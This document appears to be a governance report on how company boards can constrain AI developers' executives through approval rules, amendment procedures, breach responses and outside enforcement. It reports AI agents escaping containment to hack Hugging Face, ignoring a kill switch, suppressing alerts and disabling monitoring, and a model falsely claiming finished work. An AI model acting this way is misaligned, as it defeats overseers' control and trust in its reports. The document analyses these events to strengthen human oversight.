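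In early August the model succeeds in 20 of 50 attempts, or 40%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 54%, so the true rate could be above the threshold. The model also sometimes tells people it has finished work it never started, and no limit forbids this.

| Design | What happens to the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | The chief executive reads "reaches" as a measured rate of 50% or more, and releases the model on 1 September. The board learns the test result from the next quarterly report | Vague wording settles a doubtful case in favour of release |
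| Approval of every release | The committee sees both problems in August and refuses consent until it has better evidence | The committee spends as much time on harmless models, and shares responsibility for any harm |
| Approval only near a threshold | The confidence interval includes 50%, so the model goes to the committee | If the model had succeeded only 10 times, the committee would not have seen it or learned of its false claims |
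| Release after 14 days' notice unless the committee objects | Executives give notice on 18 August. If the committee does nothing, the model goes out on 1 September | A busy or badly informed committee can let the deadline pass |
| Approval of large training runs and internal use | The committee checks the isolation and monitoring before 1 March. Before 1 June, it can ask about tests of the model's honesty | The cyber result arrives after both votes |

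The committee can ask for 150 more attempts, which might take a few days, to test whether the true success rate is above 50%. If the model still succeeded 40% of the time over all 200, the interval would shrink to about 33% to 47%, and the committee could be fairly confident that the model was below the threshold. The false claims would be harder to resolve, because nobody has set a limit on them.

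**Approval near a threshold** saves the most time, but whoever classifies the model also decides whether the committee gets a vote. After the Hugging Face breach, Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that on a plain reading the models involved had reached OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about this. A board can reduce executives' discretion by using a test result as the trigger, such as a confidence interval that includes the threshold. It should also let any committee member call in a model that does not meet the trigger. The committee's review should cover all of a model's known problems, not only the one that prompted the review.

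**A notice period** fits Policy Governance best, because executives decide and the committee acts only when it disagrees. But executives could get around it by answering questions slowly. If the committee asked for data on the tenth day and received it on the fifteenth, the model would already have been released. The period should therefore pause while a request is unanswered, which would make requests for data like those Kolter described delay a launch automatically. The board should also put in writing that silence is not approval, so that the chief executive cannot later claim the committee's support.

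Fourteen days' notice is short for a committee that might also be dealing with an incident, but a longer period would be difficult for a company that releases four models in nine weeks. The board could require more notice for more capable models. Executives should notify the committee before they announce a release date to customers.

**Approval of training runs** is the only one of these designs that lets directors act before a model exists. A veto over releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing. It might not restrict GPT-6.1 Astra inside OpenAI either, since ITPro reported that the company did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally.

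Before a run starts, directors can check whether the model's isolation has survived recent attacks, who can stop the run, and what test results would require a halt, though they cannot judge the model's abilities. They should also approve restarts after a serious incident, when executives are likely to be impatient and the evidence about what went wrong is fresh. OpenAI's restart on 28 August was a single large decision that a committee could have reviewed. The smaller tasks that staff cleared one by one that month should stay with management.

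The board would need to define a large run. A limit based on computing power is easy to check, but a company could avoid it by splitting one run into several smaller ones. The rule should therefore count all the training that goes into a model. A more natural point for review is just before internal use begins. OpenAI already requires Astra and similar models to pass an alignment evaluation before employees can use them. The committee could receive those results and have a few days to object.

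A combination of approval and notice would probably work best for a frontier developer. The committee would have to approve releases near a threshold and the start or restart of the largest training runs. Other releases and internal use would require only notice. At OpenAI in 2026, Astra's release and the restarts after both pauses would have needed the committee's consent. Most of the other known launches could have gone ahead after a notice period, unless test results brought them close to a threshold.

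Under this combination, directors still share responsibility for a few decisions. To keep the chief executive accountable, the board can require the chief executive to sign a statement before the committee meets that the model complies with every limit, and to attach the evidence and any dissent. The committee can then refuse consent or set a condition, such as a confidence interval wholly below 50%, but it should not choose the safeguard used to meet that condition. If the released model later causes harm, the board can ask whether the chief executive's statement was accurate and complete. The committee must answer separately for whether its consent was reasonable given what it knew.

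## Changing or waiving a limit

A committee that refuses to approve a model achieves little if executives can then lower the standard it applied. OpenAI's chief executive can rewrite the company's *Preparedness Framework*, and so has to follow it only while agreeing with it. Anthropic's executives need their board's approval to change the company's safety policy, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can only advise on changes.

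A board has to allow some changes to its limits, because tests of AI models go out of date within months. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and some of the changes made it stricter. In April, for example, the trust gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. A board should be able to adopt changes like that quickly while keeping its limits hard to weaken.

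### Corrections, relaxations, waivers and silence

A correction makes a rule's wording match what the board already meant. Anthropic's February policy set a threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress into one. This could mean that AI had doubled either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress.

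A relaxation permits something that the rule used to forbid. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. In its new policy, it extended the deadline to six months, arguing that rushed tests were worse tests. That may well be true, but it isn't obvious that Anthropic needed three more months when it had missed the deadline by only three days.

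In May 2025, Anthropic began to apply a stricter security standard to some of its models. That same month, it narrowed the standard to exclude theft by employees who could access the systems that process a model's weights. Anthropic called the change minor and argued that few employees could steal a model and that the danger from weapons came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model.

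A waiver leaves the rule in place and excuses a single case. Anthropic's 2025 policy let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve interim measures if the company could not immediately put the required safeguards in place. These measures had to give the same level of assurance as the safeguards, so formally the policy waived nothing. But the people who wanted to continue decided whether the measures were good enough, and they only had to share their plan with the board and the trust.

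The last possibility is that a company promises to write a rule before a certain point and reaches that point without having written one. This is the easiest to miss because no wording changes.

Executives will naturally describe a relaxation as a correction. A board can test this by asking whether any model the company has or is training would cross the limit under one wording but not the other. In July 2026, Anthropic again revised its threshold for automated AI research, so that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but the overall pace of progress stays constant or slows. It explained that the threshold was meant to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement, which a steady pace would not show. Anthropic may always have meant this, but the revision also ruled out one way of crossing the threshold, a few months before the company warned investors that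 it might imminently cross it. When a board cannot tell whether a change is a correction or a relaxation, it should treat the change as a relaxation.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The most important relaxation so far came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0.

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
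|---|---|---|
| Main promise | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels" | To carry out the company's own plans and publish its assessment of the risks. Stronger measures are recommendations for the whole industry |
| If security falls behind | Pause training of any model at least as capable as the one that needs the stronger security | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
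| Safeguards for future models | Describe them before training or deploying a model that reaches the threshold | Recommend that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, with no fixed list of controls |
| A model that could replace an entry-level AI researcher | Write a case that the risks from misaligned goals are acceptable | No such threshold |
| Publishing changes | Before they take effect | On or before the day they take effect |

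The existing rules required the board to approve the change after consulting the trust. In February, the directors whom the trust had appointed did not yet hold a majority. Anthropic's changelog does not record what the trustees advised. The company's policy page links to marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1 to 3.4 but not for 3.0, the one version where readers most needed to see which promises had gone. (It did publish a summary of its reasons.)

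Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial had given ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly on AI safety. Third, the company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone, and it cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described the strictest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

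Anthropic considered defining the higher standards so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for that, because outsiders would have found a loose definition harder to notice than an openly weakened commitment.

The first reason does not justify dropping the pledge. Anthropic had already dealt with unclear tests by adding safeguards when it could not rule out a danger, and it could have kept doing so. The third reason is weaker than it looks, because the pledge existed for exactly the situation in which adequate safeguards were unavailable. A company that promises not to train a model without safeguards has promised to wait if nobody can build them. The case for the change therefore depends on Anthropic's argument that the world would be more dangerous if it alone waited.

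In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a detailed outside assessment published by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Under the old pledge, deploying without adequate safeguards would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps attention from regulators. A pause would also have been a credible sign to others that the danger was serious. They doubted that a report that conceded unacceptable risk but defended the release would have the same effect.

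Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the policy more favourably after studying it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the old policy made an exception for cases where competitors were careless. The old thresholds also gave the company a reason not to admit it had crossed one, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a halt. They preferred an honest statement of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep, and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place.

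That is a reasonable judgment of Anthropic's honesty, but a board trying to restrain executives loses a lot when a duty to stop becomes mostly a duty to explain. In April, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations the policy did not cover. Executives were always free to pause, so this addition does not restrain them when they would rather not.

In version 3.0, Anthropic removed the entry-level researcher threshold two weeks after admitting that it was becoming harder to show that its models fell below it. The company's separate reports on sabotage risk address some of the same concerns, so the practical effect may have been small. But a board should be suspicious whenever a company removes a rule just as it is about to apply.

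### Astra reaches a level without written safeguards

OpenAI's April 2025 framework defined Critical capabilities but did not say which safeguards a Critical model would need. According to Not For Private Gain, the company intended to update the framework before any model reached that level. It had 16 months to do so before it had to decide on those safeguards because of Astra.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI promised new safeguards and an update to the framework, 11 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, rated Astra Critical on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. Not For Private Gain found in September that OpenAI still had not updated the framework, and no later edition is known.

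OpenAI listed four safeguards for Astra: isolated testing environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger protection for the model's weights, and extra monitoring. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising these measures as it needed them, whereas under the company's framework the standards were meant to be set in advance.

OpenAI's framework requires adequate safeguards to be "specified" before development may continue. Whether OpenAI broke this rule depends on what counts as specifying them. OpenAI could argue that its list of safeguards for Astra was the specification, and that nothing required it to put the list in the framework first. On that reading, executives can choose a standard that their existing safeguards already meet.

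Safeguards are hard to design for a model that nobody has seen, and knowledge of Astra probably improved OpenAI's measures. But OpenAI could have decided long before August who would approve them. Its framework could have required the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to accept the safeguards for the first Critical model before training resumed. Without such a rule, the only written standard for OpenAI's restart was the one it set itself.

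Anthropic's old policy had a similar gap. In it, Anthropic promised to define its next set of standards later, but version 3.0 dropped those standards before they had been clearly defined. Anthropic told the public that it was withdrawing the promise, whereas OpenAI reached the threshold without having kept its own.

### OpenAI's second framework

Executives can also weaken a rule by adding a weaker one alongside it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 is the document that California can enforce with penalties. Not For Private Gain compared it with the *Preparedness Framework* on four points and called it a watered-down version.

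| Subject | *Preparedness Framework* | *Frontier Governance Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| Critical capabilities | Stop further development | No such commitment |
| Outside experts | Work with them on evaluations and on testing safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Responsible for identifying threats, judging thresholds and assessing safeguards | Does not assign it these responsibilities |
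| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |

OpenAI still calls the older framework the foundation of its approach, but it is not known to have explained the four differences. OpenAI can follow both documents at once, so the omissions do not show that it has abandoned anything.

A company has an ordinary reason to keep its legal document short. If a state can fine a developer for breaking its own published rules, the developer's lawyers will advise it to publish fewer of them. Anthropic keeps a separate document for legal compliance and says it wants its Responsible Scaling Policy to focus on the most catastrophic risks rather than cover every legal obligation.

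Staff under pressure may come to treat the document with penalties as the real rule and the other as an aspiration. The stricter promises in the *Preparedness Framework* could then lapse without anyone amending it. A board can prevent this with one sentence requiring the chief executive to follow the stricter document when two company documents cover the same activity.

### When a competitor relaxes first

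Anthropic broadened its exception for competitors' actions with each major version of its policy. Williams and Freund trace the exception to a narrow 2023 clause that allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

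Version 3.0 made the earlier exception the default. Anthropic must delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all competitors with such models can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk. In the second case, the delay lasts until Anthropic matches them. If just one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to catch up but need not delay anything. Inexpensive safeguards can therefore spread from one company to the next even when the conditions for a delay aren't met.

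OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and announce it. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. This last condition is useful, but it may be easy to meet if the other developer has almost no safeguards.

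The argument for these clauses is strongest when criminals can choose between models. If two unprotected models already offer the same help, a third company prevents very little harm by withholding its model. It also loses customers and influence. Anthropic adds that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research, and the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development.

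The argument fails for harm that a company's own models cause. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, weaker isolation at another lab would have added a second source of danger without making the break-in less harmful. A board could therefore accept a competitor clause for some limits on misuse but refuse one for limits on containment.

Suppose two developers start with strong safeguards, and each promises to keep them unless the other drops theirs. Neither has a reason to change. If they instead start with weak safeguards, and each promises to adopt strong ones once the other has, both will wait. The outcome depends on where they start, even if both companies want exactly the same thing in each case.

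Williams and Freund write that Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and could lower it, but now starts from a lower level and raises it if other labs do or if it has a clear lead. The new arrangement starts with less protection but is more stable, because under the old one a single careless competitor could release everyone else from the higher level.

Secrecy makes the wait longer because Anthropic needs "strong evidence" about all competitors with highly capable models before it has to match them, and developers rarely reveal enough about their safeguards to provide it. A single secretive company could keep the duty from ever arising, even if its safeguards were excellent. Outside auditors who could confirm each company's safeguards to the others would help more than better wording. Williams and Freund also point out that if Anthropic believes the problem is one of collective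 action, by its own logic it should push harder for regulation.

Eleven other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's. Williams and Freund worry that some will cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own promises, without adding the public reports it offered in exchange.

### What a lender asks for in return

Lenders face a similar problem when a borrower cannot keep a loan covenant, a promise in the loan agreement that protects the lender. Suppose a company owes $200 million and has promised to keep its debt to no more than 4.5 times its annual earnings. If earnings fall from $50 million to $40 million, the ratio rises from 4 to 5 and the company breaks the covenant. The lender could demand repayment, but this might bankrupt the company and leave the lender worse off.

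The borrower usually asks for a waiver instead. The lender might excuse the breach for two quarters in return for a fee of 0.25% of the loan ($500,000), an extra half a percentage point of interest ($1 million a year), monthly accounts, and a ban on dividends. If several banks share the loan, those holding a majority can normally approve the waiver. More fundamental changes, such as cutting the amount owed, usually need the consent of every affected lender.

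The borrower's executives cannot waive a loan covenant themselves, however good their reasons. The lender, which would suffer from a breach, decides after seeing up-to-date accounts and gets something in return for the extra risk. The waiver ends on a set date, after which the original covenant applies again.

A safety limit protects almost everyone, so the people it protects cannot all sign a waiver, and somebody must consent on their behalf. The nearest equivalents are OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whose members may consider only the mission in safety decisions, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company. Neither is a perfect substitute for a bank deciding whether to waive a loan's terms, because a bank that waives too easily loses its own money, while a committee member or trustee may lose only some reputation.

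The condition for a waiver also has to be something other than a fee, since a fee paid to the company's own foundation would protect nobody. A board could instead demand a smaller release, an outside test, closer monitoring or a temporary ban on training anything larger. Anthropic already asks a little more of executives who rely heavily on the argument about rivals. They must publish an analysis of the competition as well as win the approval of the board and the trust.

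### Rules for changing a safety limit

A board could write its amendment rule as another Executive Limitation:

*The chief executive shall not relax, waive or replace a safety limit, or change how the company measures compliance with it. The board may do so only if:*

- *a body with no executives among its members, and no financial stake in the company, has consented;*
- *the chief executive has given the board the old and new wording, the reasons, any objections from safety staff, and a list of the models affected;*
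- *the company has published the change and the reasons at least 30 days before it takes effect;*
- *a relaxation excludes every model already in training or under review, and expires after a year unless the same body renews it; and*
- *a waiver covers one named activity, requires a protection to make up for the one removed, and expires within 90 days.*

*If the company cannot rule out that a model has reached a level for which it has no approved safeguards, work on that model stops until the same body approves some.*

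The board should be able to tighten a limit immediately, without notice or outside consent. Corrections to a limit's wording should need only the board's approval if the safety committee agrees that they would not change whether any current model complies. The published version can leave out details that would help an attacker, but the outside body should see the full text.

The largest change for Anthropic would be to require the trust's consent, because the current policy requires only consultation. At OpenAI, the rule would move decisions about the framework from the chief executive to the board and the SSC. Several SSC members also direct the business, so the board would have to decide whether any of them has a disqualifying financial stake.

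The exclusion for models already in training will be the least popular part. A company that trains models continuously always has one under review, and a mistaken rule could hold up a harmless model for months. Executives could then ask for a waiver, but they would have to offer another protection in return and return to the board within 90 days. The board should not grant a waiver for anything irreversible, such as publishing a model's weights, because the weights would stay public after the waiver expired.

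Thirty days' notice would give staff and outside critics time to object before a change took effect. Under Anthropic's current policy, they may first see the new wording on the day it comes into force. A delay of weeks is workable even in a fast-moving industry, since OpenAI's foundation must already give California's attorney general 21 days' notice of some major changes.

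## Responding when a limit is breached

An executive may break a limit by accident, or because the board refused a waiver and the launch date was close. The directors usually cannot tell which when the first report arrives, so they need a procedure they can start before they know who is to blame.

### From the first report to a finding

Staff should contain the harm, since they can act within minutes. The directors make sure that the right activity has stopped and will not restart without their knowledge. They should not treat a stop order as proof that it has stopped. An agent failed to respond to a "kill switch" in the incident that led OpenAI to pause training in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable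 monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Staff should therefore confirm from outside the affected system that the model has stopped.

They should also save the evidence before they repair anything. Not For Private Gain noted that when OpenAI rebuilt the internal server that its agents had crashed in July, it wiped the message board the agents had been using. The engineers had no reason to think they were erasing a record, so the instruction to copy the logs has to exist beforehand.

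**Establishing the facts.** As with a routine outside examination, the board's safety committee should appoint the investigator and choose the questions. The people who ran the project should not decide which earlier incidents are related, because a breach can look like bad luck when it is considered alone. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to California, according to the state's complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

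The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, The Vanguard reported. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. Whoever is right, directors have an advantage over a state because they can simply order the company to hand over its records. They should use their own lawyer, because the company's lawyers will also be preparing its defence against lawsuits and may want as little in writing as possible.

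**Judging the interpretation.** Once the facts are clear, the directors decide whether the chief executive's reading of the limit was reasonable. A dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, shows how hard this can be. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California law by releasing the model without the protections against model misbehaviour that the company's *Preparedness Framework* requires at the High level in cybersecurity. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026) that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance". The company argued that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and it believed this model could not.

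The Midas Project replied that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release, according to the same Fortune article (2026). Boards should likewise settle what a safety limit means in advance. Policy Governance allows last-minute changes of interpretation, but for a safety limit the board should require the interpretation to be on file before the work starts. If the executive followed a filed interpretation that the board had accepted, there was no breach, and the board should rewrite the limit. If the interpretation appeared only after something went wrong, the board should be very skeptical of it and require the executive to justify it.

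**Requiring a correction.** The board states what must be true and by when, for example that by Friday no test environment can reach the internet. The executive chooses the repair, and somebody outside the project tests it. The correction should also cover every other place the same fault could exist, since engineers who fix one server may have built a dozen others the same way.

### Consequences in order of severity

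| Consequence | What the board does | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | Asks for monthly instead of quarterly reports, with some evidence from an outside examiner | An honest mistake with little danger | More reports from an unreliable source add little |
| Narrower authority | Requires consent for a type of decision the executive used to make alone | Poor judgment in one area | Directors share responsibility for those decisions |
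| Required halt | Stops a named activity until the executive meets a stated condition | The danger continues, or nobody knows the cause | Staff who did nothing wrong lose weeks of work |
| Loss of pay | Withholds a bonus or cancels shares the executive has not yet earned | The executive knew of the problem, or should have | Can encourage executives to hide breaches |
| Removal | Dismisses the chief executive | Concealment, defiance or repeated failure | Staff and investors may resist |

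These responses run from mild to severe, but a board need not use them in order. A halt depends on the danger, while pay cuts and removal depend on the executive's conduct. A serious fault may require a long halt even when the executive deserves praise for reporting it within the hour. The board may have to remove an executive who lies about a trivial fault, even if the company can continue testing the same afternoon.

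The penalty for hiding a breach must be much larger than the penalty for reporting one. Suppose an executive loses $1 million for a breach they report, and the board discovers one in five hidden breaches. If the penalty for hiding a breach is $2 million, hiding it costs the executive $400,000 on average, which is less than reporting it. The penalty has to exceed $5 million before reporting costs less. Better detection reduces the penalty a board needs. If the board found half of all hidden breaches, a $2 million penalty would make the average costs equal. A reputation for honesty also has value, but a board should not rely on that alone.

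OpenAI divides several of these powers among different groups. The Safety and Security Committee, which can require a halt, is part of the nonprofit. The public benefit corporation's board oversees the chief executive, and the agreements with the attorneys general call for that board to have a separate compensation committee. A finding by the safety committee would affect Sam Altman's pay or job only if somebody passed it on and the other directors acted.

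### Pay tied to safety

Companies in other industries have cut executives' pay after controls failed. When JPMorgan Chase suffered trading losses after changing its risk model, its board halved Jamie Dimon's pay for 2012, from about $23 million to $11.5 million. The board did not need to find that he had known about the faulty model.

After hackers linked to China and Russia got into its systems, Microsoft based a third of the individual part of each senior leader's bonus on cybersecurity, starting in July 2024. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, also asked for a smaller bonus for the preceding year, and the board cut it from $10.66 million to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose 63%, to $79.1 million, because most of it came from stock.

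Boeing changed its bonus formula in 2024, after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Financial results had counted for 75% of the company's formula. Under the new one, safety and quality made up 60% of the annual score in its commercial aircraft business.

A badly chosen measure can make such a bonus harmful. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which exploded in 2010 and killed 11 people. The company based part of its executives' bonuses on how often accidents happened and how severe they might have been. It told stockholders that 2010 was its best year ever for safety by that measure, and it paid the executives accordingly. After an outcry, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

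An AI developer that paid a bonus for having few incidents could make the same mistake, and would also give staff a reason to classify an escape as a server fault. A better scheme would take money away when the board finds a breach or a late report, and would never pay extra just because nobody reported anything.

Anthropic has enough unearned stock to make such a rule effective. Dario Amodei's 2025 package was worth $17.96 million, of which $654,167 was salary, according to Financial Express. His restricted shares became his own only after set periods of employment and once the company's stock market registration took effect, and the reported terms include no safety condition. At the end of 2025 he held about $30.3 million in unearned restricted shares. If the board cancelled a tenth of them after a serious breach, he would lose about $3 million, or more than four years' salary.

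US stock exchanges require listed companies to recover executive bonuses that were based on accounts the company later had to correct, even if the executive did nothing wrong. No equivalent rule covers a safety report that turns out to be false. A board can write such a rule into an executive's contract, but it must do so before the breach.

Cutting an executive's pay has little effect if the executive does not work for the money. In 2023 Altman told the US Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI, and the nonprofit's tax filing listed his pay that year as about $76,000. When OpenAI's directors lost confidence in him that November, cutting his salary would have accomplished little.

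### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four directors removed Altman as chief executive and from the board. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. OpenAI (2023) announced, without giving an example, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered the board's ability to do its job.

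The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed Greg Brockman as chair but expected him to stay at the company. He quit the same day. Three researchers also left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

Over the weekend the directors negotiated with Altman, then replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. By Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed it and publicly said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Many employees also expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and a mass departure would probably have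 ended that deal.

Altman returned after four days. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined the board.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal, and the firm finished in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety, as Stokel-Walker noted. According to OpenAI's summary, the old board had acted within its authority, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot examine the evidence behind either conclusion.

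Trust and safety are less separate than the summary suggests. Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If that is true, the directors could not have checked compliance with any safety limit for which they relied on his word. OpenAI's new leadership rejected her account, and Taylor pointed to the review's findings.

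One lesson from those four days is that dismissal is a poor main sanction. It is too severe for most breaches, so directors put it off while their complaints accumulate. When they do use it, they threaten the jobs and savings of employees who did nothing wrong and who have good reason to resist. Investors can also resist by offering the executive a position elsewhere. After the directors lost, their successors would have found it harder to threaten dismissal.

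Milder measures might have worked better. If the problem was inaccurate briefings, the board could have adopted a written rule against leaving directors uninformed, like Oakland Community College's. It could then have had an outsider check the next few safety reports and recorded each failure as a breach. By November, it would have had either a more candid chief executive or a record of specific breaches.

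Another interpretation is that the dismissal could have succeeded if the directors had planned it properly and explained it. WilmerHale found that they had acted in a hurry, without making a full inquiry, warning the people most affected or giving Altman a chance to respond. They did have evidence. Sutskever later testified that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct for the independent directors. But employees saw one sentence about candour, and most had to decide whether to support a leader they knew without being able to assess the accusation against him.

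However, preparation means telling people, and the directors feared, perhaps rightly, that Altman would organise against them as soon as he found out. Even a detailed explanation would not have removed Microsoft's offer or the employees' interest in the share sale.

One case is not enough to determine how much each cause contributed, but both readings support much of the same preparation. By using smaller sanctions first, a board builds the record it will need to justify a dismissal. It should also have a successor who has agreed to serve and a plan for what to tell staff and major investors on the day of the dismissal. The 2023 board named an interim successor immediately but replaced her within three days.

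### When the board does not act

A board may fail to enforce a limit because its directors agree with the executives, depend on them, or lose a dispute with them. In those cases only someone outside the company can enforce the limit, and by December 2026 several governments had some power to do so.

| Rule | What the developer must do | Possible penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware | Keep the nonprofit's control and the mission-only rule on safety | A court order | October 2025 |
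| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 |

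SB 53 is the closest of these laws to an Executive Limitation. California lets a large developer write its own framework and can penalise the developer for not following it (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025). A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review. It must also regularly send the office its assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

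Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also qualify, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face. In August the company asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

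Nobody is known to have paid a penalty under SB 53. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex might have become the law's first test, but the attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. California does not require outside audits, the subject of Illinois's SB 315, so the state may never learn that a developer broke its framework unless an employee or the developer itself reports it.

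The European rules allow larger fines. For a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine would be $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum for a single violation. The European Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market. Under the Commission's code of practice for these models, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, developers should generally submit a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. But by December the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, which is little time to investigate and fine anyone.

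The most important enforcement so far, California's lawsuit against OpenAI, relies on older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on the company at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition, partly by misleading people about its safety practices, and that its testing is a public nuisance. No court has ruled on either claim (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*). OpenAI objected that the suit appeared to single it out (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

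Bonta asks for $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be only $400,000. It would be far larger if the court instead counted every customer whom OpenAI misled. The state also wants any profits from the alleged misconduct. Its most important request for safety is that a judge order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models, which would limit the executives whether or not their board wanted it to.

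At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over different harms, namely ChatGPT's effects on children and vulnerable adults. Florida's suit names Altman personally and alleges that he and the company put speed and commercial gain ahead of users' safety, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. Florida also asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, Tom's Hardware reported. A board could impose the same kind of halt, but in this case a court would set the conditions.

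On 12 November, four private advocacy organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court-ordered changes. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers works for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which also helped write *Not For Private Gain*. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs suing under this law must show that they lost money or property, and the case could end early if they cannot.

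Political support for these state efforts is uncertain. In 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

Courts are also slow. California sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and a judgment could take years. A board can order a halt the day it learns of a breach, and it can see evidence that a state would struggle to obtain. But a board that never uses those powers leaves the response to officials who know less about the models and may impose a cruder remedy.

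### One breach, three responses

This invented case uses the earlier draft limit, which forbids testing an unreleased model while it can contact any system that can itself reach the internet. On 3 March 2028 an engineer finds that a test environment has been sending error logs to a company server with internet access. The connection had been open for 12 days. Staff close it within minutes, copy the logs and find no sign that a model used it. Internal audit then checks every other environment for the same connection.

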